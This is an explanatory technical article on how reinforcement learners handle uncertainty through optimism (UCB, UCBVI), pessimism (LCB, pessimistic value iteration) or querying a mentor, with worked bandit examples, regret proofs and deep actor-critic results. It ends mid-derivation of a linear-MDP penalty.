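# Optimism, pessimism and asking an expert: three ways for a reinforcement learner to handle what it does not know

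## What can a learner do when it does not know enough?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from rewards, numbers that measure how well its actions turned out. The program, called the learner or the agent, tries an action, receives a reward and adjusts, without being shown the right action in advance. Programs that learn this way have beaten the best human players at Go, and researchers have applied the same methods to choosing medical treatments, steering cars and placing advertisements.

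Every reinforcement learner eventually meets an action it has little data about. It can assume the action is good and try it (optimism), assume the action is bad and avoid it (pessimism), or ask an expert. Which response makes sense depends on whether the learner can still gather data, how long it will keep acting, how much damage a mistake can do, and whether there is an expert to ask.

### Bandits, Markov decision processes and value

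The simplest learning problem is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among a few options, called arms, each with an average reward that it does not know. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) explains that the name comes from slot machines, which people call bandits because the machines take their money. A website choosing which advertisement to show has this kind of problem, as does a clinical trial assigning a treatment to each new patient. In both cases, the choice affects the reward but not which visitor or patient arrives next.

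Most tasks are harder because an action also changes the situation in which the learner must act next. The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the learner got there. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action if the rule is random.

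The value of a policy is the total reward that a learner can expect from following it. For a task of $H$ steps, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, define it in a form equivalent to this:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,r_1+r_2+\dots+r_H \mid s_1=s\,\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s$ is the state in which the task begins, $r_h$ is the reward at step $h$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over everything that might happen when the learner follows $\pi$. An action also has a value, which is the total reward expected from taking it now and following the policy afterwards. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the task, while another gives no immediate reward but leads, with probability 0.7, to a state where the learner receives a reward of 1, and otherwise gives nothing. The second action has the higher value, 0.7, but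 a learner that considered only the immediate reward would choose the first.

A bandit is an MDP with one state and one step, so the value of an arm is its average reward. If the rewards and transition probabilities of a small MDP are known, a computer can find the best policy by working backwards from the last step. Finding the best policy becomes difficult when the learner has to estimate them from data.

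### What data can remove and what they cannot

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, illustrates chance in the world with a fair coin. No further information would let anyone predict heads with a better probability than 50%. If an untossed coin may be bent, a sensible person might also answer 50%, but a thousand tosses would change that answer if the coin were bent. The uncertainty about the bend is called epistemic because it comes from a lack of data. Each toss would still be uncertain after the thousand tosses had shown how bent the coin is, and statisticians call this remaining uncertainty aleatoric.

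The same holds for rewards. As a learner takes more samples of an arm, their average approaches the true average, but the next reward stays as variable as before. So only epistemic uncertainty gives a learner a reason to explore or to ask. Murphy describes how an agent that earns a bonus for visiting states it predicts badly can end up in front of a television showing random noise, because its predictions there never improve. A better bonus measures the distance between the agent's model and the truth, which falls to zero once the model is right, even if the screen is still noisy.

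The boundary between chance and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the coin example suggests. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) calls chance irreducible only "within the chosen modelling framework". *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, notes that measuring more features of each case can reduce what looked like chance, though this sometimes increases epistemic uncertainty. For example, a patient's response to a drug may look random until somebody records the relevant gene, and doctors then need data from enough patients with each variant to learn how it affects the response.

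Contrary to the other half of the textbook account, more data do not always remove epistemic uncertainty. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that it depends on where the data come from. For example, a learner might want to know a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and have two places to look. Every observation at the first place is a fresh coin flip unrelated to the bit, while every observation at the second equals the bit. The learner could collect a million observations at the first place and still know nothing about the bit, but a single observation at the second would reveal it. In a noisy version of the problem, if one observation in a thousand comes from the second place, the learner needs on the order of a thousand observations before it learns much. Epistemic uncertainty is therefore uncertainty that the right data, or an answer from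 someone who has them, would remove, though more of the same data may not reduce it at all.

### Regret and suboptimality

Researchers score learners in two main ways. For a bandit with $T$ rounds, Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, write the regret as

$$R(T)=T\mu^{*}-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{I(t)}$$

where $\mu^{*}$ is the true average of the best arm and $\mu_{I(t)}$ is the true average of the arm that the learner chose in round $t$. Regret rewards earning well while learning, since every round on a worse arm adds to the bill.

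Suboptimality, in the definition of Jin and colleagues, compares only the policy $\hat{\pi}$ that the learner finally returns with the best policy $\pi^{*}$:

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat{\pi})=V^{\pi^{*}}(s_1)-V^{\hat{\pi}}(s_1)$$

Suboptimality depends only on the learner's final policy, whatever it tried on the way. Take two treatments with true average rewards of 0.7 and 0.5. A trial that gives each to 50 patients and then recommends the better one has a regret of 10 (50 patients times 0.2) and a suboptimality of zero. A doctor who gives the worse treatment to ten patients and then recommends it has a regret of only 2 but a suboptimality of 0.2, because every later patient who follows the recommendation gets 0.2 less reward on average.

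Regret can be measured against a policy other than the best one. A hospital may care more about whether a new policy does worse than the one its doctors already follow. A learner can do very well by that standard and still fall far short of the best policy.

### Learning by acting and learning from a record

An online learner collects its own data by acting. In *Learning Upper Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL* (2025), for example, the learner computes its policy for each new episode from all the episodes before it, so a surprising result in one episode can change what it does in the next. An offline learner has a fixed dataset and cannot act before deployment. Che's *A Tutorial* (2025) gives healthcare, autonomous driving and recommender systems as fields where offline learning is attractive, because running an untested policy there is risky or expensive. But an offline learner cannot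 check its guesses, so if medical records do not show what would have happened under another treatment, it cannot find out.

The policy that produced the records is called the behavior policy, or in some papers the logging policy. Often it is a human practice, such as whatever the doctors did. How useful its records are for judging a different policy depends on their coverage, which is how well they include the states and actions that the different policy would visit. Che expresses coverage as a ratio. The probability that the policy being judged reaches a state and action is divided by that pair's share of the data, and the largest result over all pairs is the ratio. A ratio near 1 means that the data look much like what that policy would produce, and an infinite ratio means that the policy would reach a state and action missing from the data.

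Theorists once assumed a bound on this ratio that held for every policy. Che points out that this assumption is very hard to satisfy in a game like Go, where almost every position can be reached by some policy. Even if the data were spread evenly over all positions, the ratio would grow with the number of positions. A weaker assumption is that the data cover a single policy, ideally the best one.

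Either kind of learner can also ask for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that can query a mentor, meaning it can ask a person or trusted policy to show what they would do in the current situation. The mentor may be imperfect, and the paper measures the learner's regret against the mentor's performance rather than against the best possible policy.

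### One decision, four answers

An average of four rewards is less reliable than an average of a hundred, and a confidence interval quantifies the difference. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of $n$ independent rewards between 0 and 1 differs from the true average by $w$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2nw^2}$. If $w=c/\sqrt{n}$, this bound becomes $2e^{-2c^2}$, which does not depend on $n$. An interval that extends $c/\sqrt{n}$ to each side of the sample average therefore has the same guarantee for any sample size. With $c=1$ it contains the true average at least 73% of the time, and with $c\approx1.36$ at least 95%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many samples.

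Sentenac and colleagues use a half-width of $\sqrt{\log(K/\delta)/(2n)}$, where $K$ is the number of arms and a smaller $\delta$ makes an error less likely. Their interval is wider when there are more arms, because more intervals have to be right at once, but it still shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Suppose now that a learner has 129 recorded rewards, spread unevenly over three options, and must choose one. With a half-width of exactly $1/\sqrt{n}$ the record looks like this:

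| Option | Samples | Average reward | Half-width | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 to 0.70 |
| B | 25 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.45 to 0.85 |
| C | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 to 1.00 |

A learner that uses only the averages picks B. The optimistic rule, UCB (upper confidence bound), picks the option whose interval has the highest upper end, which is C, at 1.00. The pessimistic rule, LCB (lower confidence bound), picks the option whose interval has the highest lower end, which is A, at 0.50. UCB in effect adds a bonus to each average and LCB subtracts a penalty, both equal to the interval's half-width. The wider 95% intervals would not change any of these choices. A fourth learner asks a mentor instead of using the record.

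The plain average is the hardest choice to justify, although it looks neutral. B leads A by 0.05, a quarter of B's half-width. Jin and colleagues show how chance alone can produce such a lead. If every option has the same true average, the highest recorded average belongs to whichever option was luckiest, and luck shifts the recorded average most for options with few samples.

How much the other choices lose depends on C's true average, which the data hardly constrain. Suppose the true averages of A and B are 0.60 and 0.55. If C's is 0.30, UCB loses 0.30 against A in its first round. If C's observed rewards happen to keep averaging 0.50, UCB will choose C five times before C's upper end falls to 0.83, just under B's 0.85. Such losses are reasonable for a learner with many rounds ahead, and theorems bound the total regret from this kind of exploration. With one round left, exploring gains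 nothing because there is no later round in which to use the information. Sentenac and colleagues give the extreme case, in which the data contain many samples of every arm but one and the learner acts once. UCB then pulls the untried arm, even if the data include good ones.

If C's true average is 0.80 instead, LCB is the learner that does badly. It chooses A, so it gets more samples of A and none of C, and C's lower end stays at 0.00. A run of poor rewards from A could in principle make an LCB learner switch to B, but not in the version that Sentenac and colleagues analyse. They never let an arm's lower end fall, so the learner stays with its first choice. Over 1,000 rounds with A, its regret is 200. But the behavior policy, which chose A 100 times, B 25 times and C four times, would average about 0.597 a round if it continued in those proportions, while the LCB learner averages 0.60. The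 LCB learner's regret against the behavior policy is therefore about −3.5 over the same 1,000 rounds, so it meets the goal of doing no worse than before.

Coverage explains much of this. On this record, Che's ratio is 129/100, or 1.29, for the policy "always choose A" and 129/4, about 32, for "always choose C". The data provide good evidence about A but very little about C, and LCB favors actions with more evidence.

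The learner that asks can avoid both losses. If the mentor knows C's reward, one answer is enough to send the learner to C when the reward is 0.80 or keep it away when the reward is 0.30, without any bad rounds. But a mentor who has never tried C either will probably recommend A, and then the learner does no better than with LCB. Queries also take the mentor's time. A doctor who has to answer a question about each patient might as well treat the patients herself, which is why Plaut, Zhu and Russell require the rate of queries to fall towards zero as the learner gains experience.

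## Why does optimism work for a learner that explores?

In the three-option example, an optimistic learner picks option C, where it may lose 0.30 a round. The risk is acceptable because C's interval narrows with every pull, so the learner cannot keep losing that much for long. The proof that optimism works formalizes this argument using only confidence intervals and one sum.

### The proof for a bandit

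Suppose that every option's true average lies inside its interval, which extends $1/\sqrt{n}$ to each side of the sample average.

1. The upper end of the best option's interval is at least $\mu^{*}$, the best option's true average.
2. The learner picks the option with the highest upper end, so the upper end of its choice is also at least $\mu^{*}$, even if the choice is a bad one.
3. The true average of its choice is no lower than the lower end of the same interval. The loss in that round is therefore at most the distance between the two ends.

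Writing $U_I$ and $L_I$ for the two ends of the chosen interval and $n_I$ for the number of samples behind it, this gives

$$\mu^{*}-\mu_I\;\le\;U_I-L_I\;=\;\frac{2}{\sqrt{n_I}}$$

So the learner loses much only on an option with a wide interval, and pulling that option narrows the interval. The learner can choose an option that is 0.30 worse than the best only while $2/\sqrt{n}$ is at least 0.30, which holds for up to 44 samples. It therefore stops choosing that option after at most 45 pulls, with a total loss of at most 13.5. A pessimistic learner has no such limit online, because its loss can come from a better option that it never samples.

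To bound the regret, add up $2/\sqrt{n}$ over all pulls. For an option that the learner pulls $N$ times, the sum $2/\sqrt{1}+2/\sqrt{2}+\dots+2/\sqrt{N}$ is at most $4\sqrt{N}$. The total over $K$ options is largest when the learner divides its $T$ rounds evenly, $T/K$ to each, and then it comes to

$$R(T)\;\le\;K\cdot 4\sqrt{T/K}\;=\;4\sqrt{KT}$$

With three options and 10,000 rounds, the bound on regret is about 693, or 0.069 per round. With 1,000,000 rounds it is about 6,930, or 0.007 per round. The bound grows only tenfold when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold, so the average regret per round falls towards zero.

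These figures are too kind, because an interval of half-width $1/\sqrt{n}$ can miss the truth up to 27% of the time and the proof needs every interval to hold in every round. The standard algorithm, UCB, therefore widens the intervals slowly as time passes. Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, a set of lecture slides, gives the rule: pull each arm once, then always pull the arm with the highest value of

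$$\text{average reward}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}$$

where $t$ is the current round. This multiplies the two bounds above by about 4.3 and 5.3, to roughly 3,000 and 36,400. The growing logarithm also gives a second chance to an arm that was unlucky early on, since its bonus creeps up while the learner pulls other arms.

The regret is much smaller when the best arm is much better than the others. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved that UCB's regret after $T$ rounds is at most $8K\ln T/\Delta+5K$, where $\Delta$ is the gap in average reward between the best arm and the second best. With three arms and a gap of 0.2, the bound is about 1,120 after 10,000 rounds and 1,670 after a million. Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 that logarithmic growth is possible, and that no algorithm that does well on every bandit can have regret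 that grows more slowly. The square-root bound still matters because it holds however small the gap is.

### Carrying the bonus through a Markov decision process

In an MDP, the learner may have to pass through many dull states to reach one it knows little about. Imagine a corridor of 20 rooms and episodes of 20 steps. The learner starts in room 1, where staying put earns 0.1 a step, and it has never pulled the lever in room 20. If it chose left or right with equal probability at each step, it would reach the lever in time to pull it only if its first 19 moves were all to the right, which would happen about once in 524,000 episodes.

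Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this with an algorithm called UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration). Before each episode it works backwards from the last step and computes an optimistic value for every action:

$$Q(s,a)=\min\Big\{H,\;\; r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')+b(s,a)\Big\},\qquad V(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $\hat P$ is the estimated chance of moving to each next state and $b(s,a)$ is the bonus. In the simplest version the bonus is $7HL/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of visits to that state and action and $L$ is a logarithmic factor. An action the learner has never tried gets the value $H$, the maximum total reward for an episode.

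In the corridor, the optimistic learner values the untried lever at 20. It therefore also assigns 20 to being in room 20, to moving right from room 19, and so on back to room 1, where 20 beats the 2 points for staying put. The learner walks straight to the lever. If the lever gives no reward, the learner keeps returning to it until the bonus has shrunk so much that the walk no longer looks better than staying.

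The proof follows the bandit argument. With high probability every optimistic value is at least the true best value, so the loss in an episode is at most the gap between the value the learner computed for its policy and the policy's true value. Azar and colleagues follow this gap through the episode. At each step it consists of the bonus of the action taken, an estimation error of about the same size, and the gap that remains at the next step. The total loss is therefore roughly the sum of the bonuses at the states and actions the learner visited. Each bonus shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the sum over $SA$ state-action pairs grows as $\sqrt{SAT}$, just as it grew as $\sqrt{KT}$ over $K$ arms.

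The idea is older than UCBVI. R-max, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, plans as if every state and action with too few visits gave the maximum reward. The number of steps it needs before it acts almost optimally is guaranteed to grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, then bounded the regret of an algorithm called UCRL2 by $\tilde O(DS\sqrt{AT})$. The symbol $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithms, and $D$ is the diameter of the MDP, the average number of steps the quickest route takes between the two states that are farthest apart. They also proved that every algorithm has regret of at least order $\sqrt{DSAT}$ on some MDP, which left a gap of about a factor of $\sqrt{DS}$ between the two bounds.

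For tasks that come in episodes of $H$ steps, UCBVI has regret at most of order $\sqrt{HSAT}$ once $T$ is large, and no algorithm can do better than that on every MDP. The corresponding bound for UCRL2 is $HS\sqrt{AT}$. With 10 states, 3 actions, 20 steps per episode and 100 million steps in total, the two formulas give about 245,000 and 3.5 million, leaving out constants and logarithms.

Two changes account for the difference. First, UCRL2 bounds the error in the probabilities of every possible next state, while UCBVI bounds the error in a single number, the average value of the next state, which replaces $S$ by $\sqrt{S}$. Second, a refined bonus uses the variance of the next state's value instead of assuming that the value could be anything between 0 and $H$ at every step. The variances over an episode add up to the variance of its total reward, which is at most $H^2$, and this replaces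 $H$ by $\sqrt{H}$. But the best bound holds only when $T$ is at least $H^3S^3A$, which is 24 million steps even in this tiny example. In 2017 Azar and colleagues left open whether the approach could match the lower bound for shorter runs.

All these guarantees assume that the learner can recover from its mistakes. In a bandit, a bad pull affects only one round. In UCBVI's setting, each episode starts afresh, so a bad decision loses at most $H$ in reward. UCRL2 learns in one unbroken run, so its guarantee depends on the learner being able to get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average, where $D$ is the diameter. If one room locks behind the learner, $D$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Optimism is then harmful because it leads the learner to try every door, including the one to that room. Such traps are the main reason for asking a mentor.

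### Thompson sampling, and actions worth taking for information

A learner can also explore well without computing an upper bound. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, keeps a probability distribution over each arm's true average. In every round it draws one value at random for each arm and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Arms with little data have wide distributions, so they sometimes produce the highest draw. On the earlier three-option record, using normal distributions whose standard deviations are half the half-widths, Thompson sampling would choose option C in about one round in four, whereas UCB would choose it every time.

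The same method works in an MDP, where the learner draws one complete model at the start of each episode and follows the best policy for it. Azar and colleagues describe it as a practical competitor to optimism, though the guarantees they cite for the plain version hold only for regret averaged over the learner's prior beliefs. They also cite a 2017 result by Agrawal and Jia that bounds the regret on any fixed MDP, but that version draws several models and uses the most favorable, so it is partly optimistic. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) also adds optimism, but does so to make it easier to draw statistical conclusions from the data afterwards. The added optimism makes the algorithm divide its pulls evenly among equally good arms, with only a negligible share going to worse ones, so the sample sizes are predictable.

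Optimism and Thompson sampling share a weakness, which appears when pulling one arm also gives information about others. Lattimore and Szepesvari (2016), in *The End of Optimism?*, demonstrate it on a linear bandit. Each arm there is a list of known features, and its average reward is the sum of those features multiplied by unknown weights that all arms share. Their example has two features and three arms:

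| Arm | Features | True average when the weights are (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 3 | (1 − ε, αε) | 1 − ε |

Arm 3 would beat arm 1 if the second weight were more than $1/\alpha$ times the first. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the learner can check this only very slowly by pulling arms 1 and 3, because their features are nearly the same. Arm 2 measures the second weight directly, but each pull loses a full point of reward. For $\alpha=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the best possible regret after many rounds is about $8\ln T$ if the learner may use arm 2 and about $200\ln T$ if it may not.

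An optimistic learner stops pulling arm 2 before it has measured the second weight precisely. Once it has pulled arm 2 often enough to be sure that the arm's average is below 1, the upper end of arm 2's interval is never the highest again. Thompson sampling also stops too early, because arm 2 almost never produces the highest draw. Lattimore and Szepesvari prove that in examples of this kind, with $\alpha$ set according to how wide the learner's intervals are, an optimistic learner can do worse than the best algorithm by an arbitrarily large factor.

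The earlier theorems still hold, because both methods stay close to the best possible regret on the hardest problems. The failure concerns how much they lose on a particular problem over a very long run. The optimistic rule takes an action only if it might be the best one, but an action can also be worth taking for what it reveals about the others. *Information Directed Sampling for Sparse Linear Bandits* (2021) gives another such case, where only a few of many features matter and there is too little data to estimate them all. Algorithms that weigh an action's expected loss against the information it yields avoid the mistake. In the simulations of *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024), algorithms that approximate this trade-off did much better on the three-arm example than the standard optimistic and Thompson sampling algorithms for linear bandits.

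### Why deep actor-critic methods are pessimistic about values

When there are too many states to count visits, a neural network has to estimate the values. In a common design, one network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from an action, and another, the actor, chooses actions. Training pushes the actor towards actions that the critic rates highly. It also pushes the critic's estimate for a state and action towards a target, the reward received plus the critic's estimate for the next state and the actor's next action.

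Errors in this loop do not cancel out, because the actor seeks out high estimates and so finds the actions that the critic overrates. Those estimates enter the targets, and the error passes to earlier states as UCBVI's bonus does. But a bonus shrinks as the visit count grows, while a network's errors are not tied to how much data it has seen. *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues) attributes the poor record of optimism with neural networks to the difficulty of keeping estimates both accurate and above the true values.

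Most successful methods therefore train two critics and use the lower estimate in the target. TD3 and SAC, two standard algorithms for controlling simulated robots, both do this. If the critics estimate 10 and 14, the target uses 10. Nauman and Cygan (2025), in *Decoupled Policy Actor-Critic*, write this as a special case of

$$Q^{\beta}=\text{mean of the critics}+\beta\times\text{disagreement}$$

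where the disagreement is half the difference between the two. Here the mean is 12 and the disagreement is 2, so $\beta=-1$ gives 10, $\beta=0$ gives 12 and $\beta=1$ gives 14. The formula is the familiar bonus or penalty, with the disagreement in place of $1/\sqrt{n}$. The drawback of a negative $\beta$ is that an actor trained on low estimates avoids unfamiliar actions, and so never collects the data that would correct them.

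Moskovitz and colleagues, who presented their method (TOP) in 2021, let the learner find the right amount of pessimism by trial and error. At the start of each episode a small bandit algorithm picks $\beta=-1$ or $\beta=0$, and both networks train with that value. The bandit's reward is the improvement in the episode's score over the previous episode. They also replaced each critic's single estimate with a distribution of possible returns, to separate chance from epistemic uncertainty. They tested each change alone on simulated robots, with a million steps and ten runs for each task:

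| Task | TD3 | With return distributions only | With the bandit only | TOP (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 5,386 | 5,003 | 5,445 | 5,899 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,566 | 11,170 | 12,477 | 13,144 |
| Hopper | 3,390 | 3,392 | 3,458 | 3,688 |
| Ant | 4,242 | 5,642 | 6,096 | 6,336 |

The bandit alone produced most of the gain on HalfCheetah and Ant but very little on Humanoid, where only the combination helped. With $\beta$ fixed, the learner did better at 0 on HalfCheetah and at −1 on Hopper, and TOP matched the better choice on both. On Ant, TOP grew more pessimistic for the first half of training and more optimistic afterwards. However, $\beta=0$ is only the plain average of the two critics, which Moskovitz and colleagues count as optimistic because it tends to be too high. The experiment therefore shows that the best degree of pessimism varies, but it provides little evidence about the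 deliberate upper bounds in the theorems.

*DROP* (Kobayashi, 2024) trains a set of critics that range from optimistic to pessimistic, an arrangement that neuroscientists have proposed for dopamine neurons. An optimistic critic reacts more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones, and a pessimistic critic does the reverse. The actor then learns from the median of the critics' signals. Kobayashi reports that this method learned all the benchmark tasks, while the neuroscientists' original rule made learning unstable.

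Nauman and Cygan instead split the two jobs between two actors. An optimistic actor, trained on a high estimate, chooses the actions the learner tries. A pessimistic actor, trained on a low estimate, supplies the next actions in the critic's targets and is the policy they evaluate at the end. A penalty keeps the two actors from becoming too different, because the critic cannot estimate the value of the pessimistic actor's actions well from data about very different behavior. The algorithm adjusts both the penalty and the degree of optimism during training.

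They compared this design, called DAC, with TD3, SAC, TOP and two other methods on 30 simulated movement and manipulation tasks, with ten runs for each. All the methods used the same network sizes and shared settings. DAC reached the best competitor's final score in 60% of the steps and took about 15% more computing time than SAC. In the longer preprint, *On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents* (2023), they also trained it for three million steps on simulated dogs and humanoids. With a slightly larger critic, it did marginally better on the dog tasks than TD-MPC, a method that learns a model of the world and plans with it, using about three times as many parameters.

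Nauman and Cygan also removed parts of DAC one at a time, on 15 of the tasks and for 500,000 steps. With scores scaled so that the full method gets 1.00, a version without the penalty scored 0.42 with two network updates per step and 0.77 with sixteen. A version that used the optimistic actor for both jobs scored 0.08 with two updates and 0.17 with sixteen. In these tasks, optimism helped in choosing what to try only while the value targets stayed pessimistic.

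## Why does the bonus change sign when the data are fixed?

Zhang tells students in the lecture slides *Offline RL* that any exploration method built on a bonus becomes an offline method if they change the plus sign before the bonus to a minus. Jin and colleagues explain the sign change by splitting suboptimality into parts, and the split is easiest to see in a bandit.

### Two errors that can cause a loss

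Let $\hat Q(a)$ be the score a learner gives to arm $a$, which may be the plain average, the average plus a bonus, or the average minus a penalty. The learner picks the arm $\hat a$ with the highest score, while the arm with the highest true average $\mu$ is $a^{*}$. Adding and subtracting the two scores splits the loss into three parts:

$$\mu(a^{*})-\mu(\hat a)=\underbrace{\hat Q(\hat a)-\mu(\hat a)}_{\text{overestimate of the chosen arm}}+\underbrace{\mu(a^{*})-\hat Q(a^{*})}_{\text{underestimate of the best arm}}+\underbrace{\hat Q(a^{*})-\hat Q(\hat a)}_{\text{optimization term}}$$

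The optimization term is never positive because the greedy learner chooses $\hat a$, the arm with the highest score. A loss can therefore occur only if the score is too high for the chosen arm or too low for the best one.

Suppose the scores are plain averages. The best arm does not depend on the data, so the error in its average cancels out over many datasets. The error in the chosen arm's average does not cancel out, because the learner favors arms that happened to have high rewards in the data. Jin and colleagues call this effect spurious correlation, and they call the error on the best arm intrinsic uncertainty.

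In an MDP the errors add up over the steps of an episode. Let $\iota_h(s,a)$ be the error at step $h$: the true expected reward plus the average estimated value of the next state, minus the learner's score for that action. It is positive when the score is too low. Then

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi)=-\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[\iota_h(s_h,a_h)\big]+\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}\big[\iota_h(s_h,a_h)\big]+\text{optimization term}$$

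One sum is over the states and actions that the learned policy $\hat\pi$ would visit, and the other is over those that the best policy $\pi^{*}$ would visit. The optimization term is again at most zero for a greedy learner.

Now suppose that every estimate lies within some known distance $\Gamma$ of the truth, where $\Gamma$ is larger for states and actions with less data. The learner can leave its estimates alone, subtract $\Gamma$ or add it:

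| Score | Overestimate, at each step of the learned policy | Underestimate, at each step of the best policy | Bound on the total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| estimate − Γ | at most 0 | at most 2Γ | 2Γ summed along the best policy's path |
| estimate + Γ | at most 2Γ | at most 0 | 2Γ summed along the learner's own path |
| estimate alone | at most Γ | at most Γ | Γ summed along both paths |

The penalty removes the spurious correlation and leaves the uncertainty along the best policy's path. The bonus does the opposite.

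All three bounds hold whether or not the learner can collect more data, but exploring uncertain paths helps only if it can. An online learner that adds the bonus follows the path it chooses, and each visit shrinks $\Gamma$ there. As in the proof for UCBVI, the sum of the bonuses it meets therefore grows only as the square root of time. If the path turns out to be poor, the learner takes a loss but gains data it can use in the next episode. An offline learner that adds the bonus takes the same loss and has no next episode. It also tends to choose the path where $\Gamma$ is largest, which is the one its dataset describes worst.

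### Eleven arms

Suppose a learner has eleven arms whose rewards have noise with a standard deviation of 1. One arm has a true average of 1 and 100 samples. The other ten each have a true average of 0 and one sample. The good arm's recorded average is almost always between 0.8 and 1.2, but a bad arm's single reward can easily be 1 or more, and the learner sees ten such rewards.

A learner that follows the plain average picks a bad arm about 82% of the time. With a penalty of $2/\sqrt n$, it picks a bad arm about 2.6% of the time. With a bonus of the same size, it picks the good arm in fewer than one in a million datasets. A bad arm loses exactly 1, so the average losses are about 0.82, 0.026 and 1.

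A typical dataset shows where each loss comes from. The highest of ten such single rewards is about 1.54 on average, so let the luckiest bad arm have that record and let the good arm's average be exactly 1:

| Rule | Score of good arm | Score of luckiest bad arm | Overestimate of chosen arm | Underestimate of good arm | Optimization term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.00 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0.00 | −0.54 | 1 |
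| Penalty | 0.80 | −0.46 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Bonus | 1.20 | 3.54 | 3.54 | −0.20 | −2.34 | 1 |

The pessimistic learner underrates the good arm by 0.20, and this does no harm because it underrates the bad arms by much more.

The behavior policy that produced this record chose the good arm 100 times in 110, so it averages a reward of about 0.91 a round. LCB averages about 0.97, while choosing the arm with the highest raw average gets only 0.18, far worse than the behavior policy.

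A penalty of $2/\sqrt n$ is not always large enough. With 100 bad arms instead of ten, the LCB learner would pick a bad arm about 23% of the time, because at least one arm's single reward is then likely to exceed the penalty of 2. Raising the penalty to $3/\sqrt n$ lowers this to about 1%.

The bonus makes sense if the learner can keep acting. By the argument that bounds UCB's regret, as long as the intervals hold, the learner can choose a bad arm only while $4/\sqrt n$ is at least 1, which means up to 16 samples. It therefore pulls each bad arm at most 16 more times and loses at most 160 in total, whether it acts for a thousand rounds or a million. Offline, it loses 1 in every round that its recommendation is used.

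### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues turn the penalty into an algorithm for MDPs, pessimistic value iteration. Like UCBVI, it works backwards from the last step of the episode. At step $h$ it does four things:

1. It estimates, from the dataset, the reward for each state and action plus the average value of the next state.
2. It subtracts the penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$.
3. It truncates the result, raising anything below 0 to 0 and lowering anything above $H-h+1$, the most reward that can remain, to that number.
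4. In each state it picks the action with the highest result, and that result becomes the state's value for the step before.

The penalty must be an uncertainty quantifier. This means that, with probability at least $1-\xi$, every estimate from the first operation is within $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ of what it would be if the learner knew the true rewards and transition probabilities. If so, every error $\iota_h$ lies between 0 and $2\Gamma_h$, and the decomposition gives

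$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}\big[\,2\Gamma_1(s_1,a_1)+2\Gamma_2(s_2,a_2)+\dots+2\Gamma_H(s_H,a_H)\,\big]$$

In the corridor of 20 rooms, UCBVI walks straight to the untried lever. Pessimistic value iteration instead gives the lever a value of 0, because with no data the penalty has to be as large as the whole range of possible values. If the dataset contains many episodes of standing still in room 1, the learner stands still and collects its 2 points. It misses whatever reward the lever gives, and the bound reflects this, since $\Gamma$ is large on the best policy's path if that path ends at the lever.

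The theorem needs no assumption about coverage. It requires only that the data come from the same MDP, and the policy that collected them may change over time or even choose its actions adversarially. If the data cover the best policy poorly, the bound still holds but is large. In the eleven-arm example the bound is 0.4, twice the good arm's penalty. If the good arm were the one with a single sample, the bound would be 4, which is more than the largest possible loss. The bound does not depend on how often the dataset contains bad actions, so a dataset full of poor decisions can still yield a good policy if it includes enough of the right ones.

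The argument also works with another policy in place of $\pi^{*}$. Zhang gives the bandit version, in which the loss against any comparison arm shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples of that arm. A pessimistic learner thus has a useful guarantee against the best policy that its data cover, even if the data do not cover the best policy overall.

When there are too many states to count visits, the learner needs another measure of uncertainty. In a linear MDP each state and action has a list of $d$ known features, $\phi(s,a)$, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them. Jin and colleagues estimate the values by regression and use the penalty

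$$\Gamma_h(s,a)=\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^{\top}\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\qquad \Lambda_h=I+\sum_{\tau=1}^{K}\phi(s_h^{\tau},a_h^{\tau})\,\phi(s_h^{\tau},a_h^{\tau})^{\top}$$

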